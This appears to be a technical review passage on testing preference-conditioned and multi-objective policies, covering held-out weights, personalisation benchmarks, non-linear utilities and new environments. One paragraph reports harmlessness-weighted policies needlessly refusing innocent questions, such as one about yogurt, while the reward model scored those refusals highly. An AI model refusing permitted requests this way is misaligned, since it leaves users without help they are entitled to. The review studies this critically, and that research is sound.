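MOC trains on weights fixed in advance. Lee, Cho and Park tested how much the choice of training weights matters by training the same conditioned model on weights drawn from three symmetric Dirichlet distributions. With two objectives, one of them gets over 90% of the weight in about 0.2% of draws when the concentration is 5, 20% when it is 1 and 41% when it is 0.5.

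For harmlessness and helpfulness, the centre-heavy distribution (concentration 5) worked best of the three. The model spread its responses across the front although it had hardly ever trained near the vertices. For humour and helpfulness, the same distribution made the front collapse, and the edge-heavy distribution (concentration 0.5) recovered it. The model and training method were the same for both pairs, so a policy that generalises to rarely trained preferences on one pair of objectives is weak evidence that it will do so on another.

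Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It starts from uniform draws and repeats two steps:

1. It draws weights for eight prompts, generates responses and scores them. It then shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards weights where the weighted score was low.
2. It draws weights for 64 prompts from the shifted distribution and trains the policy on them with PPO.

The shift multiplies each concentration parameter α_i by exp(−η g_i), where η is a step size and g_i estimates how much the average score would rise if α_i increased. MAESTRO converts the scores into something close to ranks within the batch before weighting them in the first step, so that a reward with large values doesn't dominate.

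Lee, Cho and Park argue for considering more than average utility. Suppose 10% of preferences are hard to serve. A policy that gains 1 unit of utility on the other 90% and loses 1 on the hard ones raises average utility by 0.8 but lowers the worst case by 1. Training to maximise average utility would favour that policy.

An evaluator can choose test preferences in the same way, by starting with a grid, finding where the policy does worst and testing more weights there. But MAESTRO's adversary targets low utility, which does not always mean high regret. In the running example, the correct agent's utility is lowest in the middle third, where it already plays the best policy, so the adversary would direct training there for no benefit. The constant agent has a utility of 7 everywhere, so the adversary would have no reason to prefer any weights, although regret is 3 at the vertices.

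A search for test preferences should therefore look for high regret, which requires a reference at each weight. Separately trained models can serve as that reference. Lee, Cho and Park trained eleven such models for one pair of objectives, which took 102 GPU-hours, while MAESTRO took 9. MAESTRO matched or beat these models, so they are a useful reference but not the optimum. The evaluator should also rescore the worst preferences with fresh responses, since some will have looked bad by chance.

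On BeaverTails, a set of largely harmful questions, the strongest rival was Bone Soups, a refinement of Rewarded Soups. The scores are averages over five seeds on an eleven-weight grid:

| Objectives | Measure | MAESTRO | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless–helpful | Delivered expected utility | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Harmless–helpful | Utility at the worst-served weight | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Humour–helpful | Delivered expected utility | 1.51 | 1.23 |
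| Humour–helpful | Utility at the worst-served weight | 1.08 | 0.67 |

MAESTRO's gain over Bone Soups is larger at the worst-served weight than on average, as its designers intended. However, the two methods differ in much more than their training weights, so the comparison with the three fixed distributions isolates the adversary's effect better. On harmless–helpful, MAESTRO kept the full span of the best fixed distribution and achieved better trade-offs along it. It improved more clearly on humour–helpful, where none of the fixed distributions covered the hard regions. The researchers did not withhold a region in either comparison, because MAESTRO can draw any weight during training.

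On a summarisation task, MAESTRO came third on delivered utility and did worse than Bone Soups at the worst-served weight. The task's two objectives, a good summary and faithfulness to the original post, barely conflict. Lee, Cho and Park measured this by checking how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Agreement was 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness, 36% to 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for the summarisation pair, where 50% would mean no relationship. With a different summary model, MAESTRO gave nearly the same responses at every weight, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly. An evaluator who finds a collapsed front should check how often the reward models agree before attributing the collapse to the policy.

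Lee, Cho and Park also tested a trained policy on a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on. Because the prompt describes each objective in words, they only had to change the text in front of the question. A policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of a front for humour and helpfulness, and its scores spanned four to five times the range of the original model's on the same prompts. A policy trained on humour and helpfulness also generalised to harmlessness and helpfulness.

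They conclude that MAESTRO learns to read and act on a stated preference in general. That may be right, but the two pairs share helpfulness, so only one objective is new each time. The prompt also describes humour as brief and casual and helpfulness as thorough and detailed. A policy that had only learned to write less as the weight on helpfulness fell would move in the right direction on both pairs.

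### When the reward model is wrong

Lee, Cho and Park tested whether the policies had fitted particular reward models by rescoring the existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's front collapsed. RiC had learned to reproduce target values from specific reward models, and much of its apparent success didn't transfer to other reward models with the same purpose.

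The rescoring also revealed a flaw that affected every method. On HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations with an assistant, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the new one penalised them. No choice of test weights could have exposed this flaw under the training reward model. He and colleagues used prompts from the same dataset and a harmlessness model of the same type, so some of MOC's harmlessness scores may also reflect needless refusals.

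A second reward model catches only the errors it doesn't share with the first, but people can notice others. In one of MOC's published examples, with a weight of 0.97 on helpfulness, the model is asked about fruit for someone with low potassium. It lists bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes, which He and colleagues judge better than RiC's vaguer answer. But apples, grapes and most berries are low in potassium, so a dietitian might rate the list much lower.

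### Rare requests and side effects

Studies of steerability test whether a model can produce whatever combination of properties a user requests. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules instead of reward models to measure four properties of text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request specifies a target level for each property, whereas a preference vector specifies how much each objective matters.

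Chang and colleagues were concerned that test sets built from real conversations contain mostly common requests. People often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter. A language model's training data is similarly uneven, so a combination of properties can be nearly absent from it even if each property is common. They therefore sampled requests evenly, with 32 goals for each of 64 source texts.

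Their main measure, steering error, is the distance between the requested levels and those of the rewritten text. They split it into two parts. If z₀ is the original text's position, z* the target and z the result:

miscalibration = size of (z* − z) along the requested direction / |z* − z₀|

side effects = size of (z* − z) at right angles to that direction / |z − z₀|

Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 with no change in formality, and both rise by 0.3. The steering error is 0.32, the miscalibration is 0.25, and the side-effect score is 0.71, which means the text moved as far in an unrequested direction as in the requested one.

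Llama 3.3 70B performed best on side effects among the tested 2025-era models, with a median of 0.72. Its steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random levels. When asked only for harder text, it also made the text more formal. Its error was 0.40 on requests that followed this tendency and 0.54 on requests that went against it, such as requests for harder but less formal text. An average over common requests would hide this difference.

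Further experiments used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and only two properties. Picking the best of 128 responses cut the mean steering error from 0.30 to 0.21, so the model could produce better responses than it usually did. This difference resembles the gap between best-available and delivered utility. Reinforcement learning that penalised steering error reduced it to 0.12 on source texts kept out of training.

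Training requests changed one property at a time, so requests to change both tested a new combination. Chang and colleagues report that the trained model handles conflicting changes better, citing a fall from 0.114 to 0.005 in the difference in side effects between conflicting and matching requests. The difference shrank mainly because side effects on matching requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on conflicting requests fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317. The comparison unfairly favours the original model, however, because it sometimes copied the source text unchanged, which avoids side effects.

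### From held-out weights to held-out people

A system can fail a new person even if its policy responds perfectly to every weight vector. The evaluator knows a held-out vector exactly, but a new person doesn't come with one. Someone who types "80% harmless" has probably never seen the reward model's scale, so the number may not express the trade-off they want. They may also care about something that no objective measures, or apply a rule that no weighted sum can represent.

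Several personalisation methods infer the weights from choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) models a person's reward for a response as a weighted sum of features, the same linear form as in Barreto's earlier work on successor features. The system learns the features from many raters' comparisons. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights to a few of that person's comparisons.

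The test used 500 held-out synthetic users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, the model predicted about 70% of a new user's choices. Two general-purpose language models from 2024, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. But these users' choices exactly follow a weighted sum of these features, so the test can't show how well the model would predict choices that don't fit such a formula.

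Held-out synthetic users can also have the same preferences as training users. If each feature has a 90% chance of being liked, a quarter of all users like every feature, and many held-out users will match training users exactly. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users and held out one at a time. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, each of those reward models averages over many people, which smooths out individual differences.

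Their theory also explains how many people a test needs. If m people each supply n comparisons, the variance of the average test result is:

( variance between people + average variance within a person / n ) / m

More comparisons per person shrink only the second term, just as more episodes can't reduce the variation between training runs.

The two datasets in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) illustrate the choice between testing on more users and having more comparisons per user. Both divide their users equally into seen and unseen groups, and the method adapts to each unseen user from a few examples. The Reddit summarisation data has 40 users with about 3,750 comparisons each, so only 20 are unseen. PRISM, a collection of conversations with feedback from participants, has 1,287 users with about six conversations each, so roughly 640 are unseen. If accuracy averaged 70% and varied between people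 with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the Reddit average would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. PRISM's would be about 1.1 points, even with just three test comparisons per person. But three comparisons per person are too few to identify which individuals the system serves badly.

A test of personalisation also needs a baseline without information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses, in which one meets a particular user's criteria and the other is designed to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality. The preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria, and the others averaged about 1.5.

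In the main test, the reward models receive only the question and the responses, with no information about the user, like the blind game-playing agents. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response at most 75.94% of the time in any of three subject areas. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation, but the accuracy is surprisingly high for a blind test. They attribute the high accuracy to overlap between personal criteria and general ideas of a good answer. The annotators also rated the rejected responses slightly lower on general quality, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, which may help. A system that claims to personalise should beat this blind score, but the specially trained personalised models didn't, with accuracies between 49% and 68%.

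It is easier to test whether a model predicts a person's choices between existing responses than whether it generates new responses that the person would prefer. In *LoRe* (2025), Bose, Xiong and colleagues point out that an evaluator can withhold some of a person's recorded comparisons for testing, but can't ask that person about a response that a model writes later. Researchers usually use a language model as the judge instead. Bose and colleagues warn that such judges favour majority tastes over minority ones, so they are least reliable for the people personalisation is supposed to help.

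The direct solution is to test with real people again. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) recruited 28 volunteers and used 15 comparisons from each to estimate their weights and another 15 for evaluation. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. If the 420 evaluation votes were independent, the interval would be about half as wide. The extra width is consistent with the benefit varying from person to person.

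These votes come from the people whose preferences the system tried to learn, so they reflect failures that a reward model could miss. But they mix personal fit with general quality, since a volunteer may prefer a response that almost anyone would find better. Showing each volunteer some responses tailored to a different volunteer would separate the two. If those responses win as often as the ones tailored to the volunteer, the system has improved its answers in general without learning individual preferences.

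## Tests that change the objectives, the utility function or the environment

Tests on held-out weights don't cover a new user who wants to avoid something that every training preference rewarded, or who insists on a minimum that no weighted sum can express. They also don't cover buildings or terrain that the system has never encountered.

### Negative weights

A negative weight means that the user wants less of an objective. Policy A, which returns (10, 1), scores 9 under weights of 1 and −1. A policy that returned (10, 0) would score 10, although A dominates it. A set that contains a best policy for every vector in the preference simplex can therefore lack the best policy for a user with a negative weight.

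*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) tested negative weights in a simulated room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons. Each weight is the reward for picking up one type of object. The agent trained on four tasks, each of which rewarded one type and gave the others zero weight. The held-out tasks included easy ones close to training, such as (0, 0.9, 0, 0.1), and harder ones with only positive, only negative or mixed weights. For example, (1, −1, 0, 0) rewards the agent for picking up one type of object and penalises it for picking up another.

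The network takes a weight vector as input and predicts how many objects of each type the best policy for that vector would collect. The agent did not learn further at test time. It could follow the network's prediction for the new vector, use generalised policy improvement to combine the policies for the four training vectors, or combine those four with the policy predicted for the new vector.

All three options did better than ordinary conditioned networks, which also generalised fairly well. Combining the four trained policies worked better than using the prediction for the new vector. Adding that prediction to the four sometimes worsened the results, especially with negative weights. Borsa and colleagues think its estimates were probably inaccurate in those cases. Generalised policy improvement acts on the highest estimate, so one overestimate can lead it to choose a worse action.

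The negative weights were also not entirely new to the network, even though no training task had any. During training, the algorithm updated the network on vectors drawn from a normal distribution around the current task. Each of the task's three zero weights was as likely to become negative as positive, so about seven in eight of these vectors had at least one negative weight. Widening the distribution improved the prediction for the new vector until it nearly matched the combined policies.

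If every weight is negative, an agent gets the highest possible score, zero, by touching nothing. Such a task needs an idle agent as a baseline.

In a smaller problem, combining trained policies worked badly. A traveller can go straight to the best café or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to search for a place that serves both coffee and food. Searching is never worthwhile for someone who wants only coffee or only food, so an agent that combines the policies for those two preferences never searches. With the combined policies, a traveller who wants both equally gets 0.71 instead of the possible 0.93. The new network came close to the optimum on most preferences. Combining policies had worked in the room because the trained policies already included the behaviours needed there.

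Both experiments support claims about new combinations of known objectives, but neither introduces a new objective. MAESTRO's transfer between objective pairs did introduce one, by describing humour or harmlessness in the prompt.

### Users who need a minimum

A policy that is optimal for every weighted sum can still fail a user who needs a minimum amount of each objective. Suppose the achievable policies are A, C and a new policy E, which return (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5) respectively. At every weight, the better of A and C scores at least 5.5 and E scores 5, so the agent never chooses E. But a user who needs at least 4 units of each objective can use only E.

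Choosing between A and C at random doesn't help. The average return is (5.5, 5.5), which meets both minimums and dominates E, but every episode misses one of the minimums. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that maximises speed for half the year and comfort for the other half, so that both averages are good but no day is satisfactory.

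An evaluator who uses a non-linear utility has to specify whether the utility applies to the average return or to the return of each episode. With a weighted sum, both give the same result. If a non-linear utility applies to each episode, the Pareto front of average returns can leave out the policy that users need. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) contains a case study in which a policy with dominated average returns is the best choice for two users.

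Utility can also apply to each time step. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem can involve all three timescales. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three toxic tasks over 30 days. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day, and more gradually around 400 units in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives about 17.5 units a day, which is fairly safe on any one day but adds up to 525 in a month. A schedule that keeps this worker on the task can therefore pass a test of daily harm but fail one of monthly harm. Giving the task to a colleague, however, exposes them to an average of at least 28 units in a day.

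The distinction matters for agents that use successor features. Mertens and colleagues explain that a designer can add a per-step utility as an extra feature, but that successor features can't in general represent a non-linear utility of the total return. Success with new weights, including negative ones, is therefore no evidence that such an agent could serve a user who needs a minimum total return over the whole episode.

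### Drawing non-linear utilities for a test

Non-linear utilities have no equivalent of the preference simplex, so there is no standard way to draw them uniformly. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated 20 training utilities with neural networks that they optimised to differ from each other, and trained a separate policy for each.

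They also tested these policies on preferences of a different form. The first test used 100 random sets of constraints, each requiring certain weighted sums of an episode's returns to reach given thresholds. The second used 100 random weightings that rewarded high average returns and penalised variation between episodes. On the Hopper robot, their method satisfied the constraints with an average probability of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the best of four other methods. It led or tied on the constraint test in all five tasks and led on the second test in three of them.

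This is a more demanding test than a new set of weights, but its design favours the new method. Cai and colleagues drew the thresholds from the range of returns that their own policies had achieved. Rival methods were penalised for thresholds they could not reach but got no credit for returns beyond that range. The new method also had 47% higher expected utility on Hopper with ordinary linear preferences, so part of its lead may come from better policies in general.

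Each test preference was also scored using whichever policy in the set served it best. *UC-MOA* (2025) extends the approach to language models by giving the model an index that stands for one of the utility functions. The index doesn't describe the function, so the model has no basis for interpreting an index it wasn't trained on.

Deschamps and colleagues give their policy a description of the utility function. They divide the space of possible returns into a grid, calculate the average utility in each cell, and use these averages to scale the network's parameters. They train a single network on one utility function after another.

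Each utility assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to each cell, with the values arranged so that better returns never have a lower utility. The 30 or 100 test utilities are new functions drawn from the same distribution as the training utilities, of which there are 20 in the longer experiments.

That distribution almost never produces a user with strict minimums, like the one in the paper's car example. On a three-by-three grid, a user who needs at least the middle level of both objectives has a utility near 1 in four cells and near 0 in the other five. The chance that nine random values contain four above 0.9 and five below 0.1 is about one in eight million.

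After training on the whole sequence, the network had an average utility of 0.77 on the test utilities in a four-room navigation task, compared with 0.51 for the same algorithm without the scaling. In the fruit-tree task, both scored 0.27. Every agent there had settled on a choice that suited the first training utility and never changed it. A standard measure of transfer to later utilities was still positive, between 0.26 and 0.37, because it averages raw utility and even an unsuitable fruit can have some value. Regret would show the failure more clearly, and it is easy to calculate in a tree with 128 fruits.

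### New environments

The environment can also change while the user's preferences stay the same. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the goal as finding, for each preference vector, the policy with the highest average utility across environments. If the developer doesn't want to assume a utility function, the goal is to find the larger set of all policies that are undominated in at least one environment.

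Their benchmark has six domains, in which they vary properties such as gravity, wind, friction, body mass and maze layout. They trained eight multi-objective algorithms, not all of which could run in every domain, and changed the environment at random after each episode. For algorithms that use linear preferences, they drew a new preference vector uniformly from the simplex for each test episode.

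Their main metric compares the agent's front with the best known front for the same environment:

NHGR = normalised hypervolume of the agent's front / normalised hypervolume of the best known front

Normalisation rescales each objective so that the best known front runs from 0 to 1, and the reference point is zero on every objective. If the true front is unknown, specialist agents trained in that environment alone provide an estimate. The best algorithm in each domain scored as follows, averaged over the middle half of the results:

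| Domain | Best NHGR |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| LavaGrid (maze) | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.07 |

Comparing each agent with specialists improves on raw scores because it accounts for some environments being harder than others. The choice of reference point is less helpful. In the running example, normalisation turns A, B and C into (1, 0), (0.67, 0.67) and (0, 1). A and C then cover no area, so the constant agent, which always plays B, gets a perfect score of 1, while an agent that reaches A and C but not B gets 0. Teoh and colleagues also propose a ratio based on expected utility for cases where the users' utility functions are known.

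Where possible, Teoh and colleagues placed the test environments at the limits of the training ranges. The scores therefore mainly measure how well one agent can learn many environments at once. The agents scored close to zero on the one Super Mario stage that was truly held out. The researchers suspect that the agents had memorised the other stages, but the best overall score was 0.07, so the agents had little skill to transfer.

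They also looked for the weights that made a trained Hopper agent earn the most under the robot's original single reward, which mainly pays for moving forward and staying upright. In the default environment, forward speed received 84% of the weight. On a slippery floor, speed received 52% and keeping the torso high received 40%. In the hardest environment, the largest weight, 47%, was on limiting control effort. A preference test in one environment may therefore not carry over to others, because weights that produce the intended behaviour in one can produce the wrong behaviour in another.

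*BEAVER* applies the same framework to heating and cooling a building, with comfort and energy savings as the objectives. An agent trained in one building had an expected utility between 9,320 and 9,470 with four types of wall insulation, but only 9,140 with a fifth. Training on a mix of buildings raised the expected utility with the fifth type only to 9,150.

The lower score could mean that the agent generalises badly to that building, or that any controller would struggle there. Varied training didn't help, which makes the second explanation more plausible, although the agent also couldn't observe which building it was in. Comparing the agent with a specialist trained in that building would help to settle the question.

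The same doubt applies to the climate tests. An agent trained in a warm marine climate scored 9,670 there and between 8,710 and 9,580 in five other climates. These are again best-available scores, and an operator could find the best policy for the new conditions only by trying the candidates in those conditions or in an accurate simulation of them.

### Separating a new preference from a new environment

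If an agent fails when both the preference and the environment are new, the cause could be either one or the combination. An evaluator can separate these causes by testing all four cases and measuring regret in each. For example, the average regrets might be:

| | Trained environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preference | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New preference | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The new preference alone adds 0.2 to the regret, and the new environment alone adds 0.4. If the two effects added up, the regret with both would be 0.7, so the remaining 0.5 comes from the combination. The comparison works only if each regret is measured against the best policy for that preference in that environment. Otherwise, a harder environment looks like a failure to generalise. FP2's tests on withheld robots could not separate the causes, because the body and the available trade-offs changed together.

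*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design in a small grid where the agent must reach a good square and avoid a bad one. The researchers vary the penalty for each step, which changes the reward, and the probability that a move goes in the intended direction, which changes the environment. They tested four agents on 620 combinations of these values. Nearly all the combinations were absent from training but within the full range of training values.

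| Agent | Step costs in training | Move probabilities in training | Average value error | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.02 and 0.2 | 0.65 and 0.95 | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | 0.02 and 0.2 | 0.65 and 0.95 | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust, only cost varied | 0.02 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust, only probability varied | 0.1 | 0.65 and 0.95 | 0.263 | 91.3% |

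The agent trained on varied costs predicted values well across all costs, but only when the move probability was close to its training value of 0.8. The agent trained on varied probabilities did so across all probabilities, but only when the cost was close to 0.1. Testing each agent by varying only the factor that varied in its training would have made it appear to generalise well.

The second of these agents still chose the correct action 91.3% of the time, because an error in the predicted values doesn't always change which action looks best. Neither measure shows how much reward the agents lose by choosing wrong actions, so regret would be a useful addition.

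Nikulski and colleagues also extend the successor-features bound to new environments. A change in dynamics adds two terms to the bound. Compared with the term for a change in weights, these have extra factors of 1/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ)², which are 100 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The bound describes only the worst case, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent that copes with new weights will cope equally well with new dynamics.

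The comparison between the first two agents is harder to interpret because, although both trained in the same four environments, only the robust agent received the true move probability at test time. Nikulski and colleagues attribute its lead to representing rewards and dynamics separately, but knowing the probability may explain much of it. Giving the other network the probability as an ordinary input would test this.
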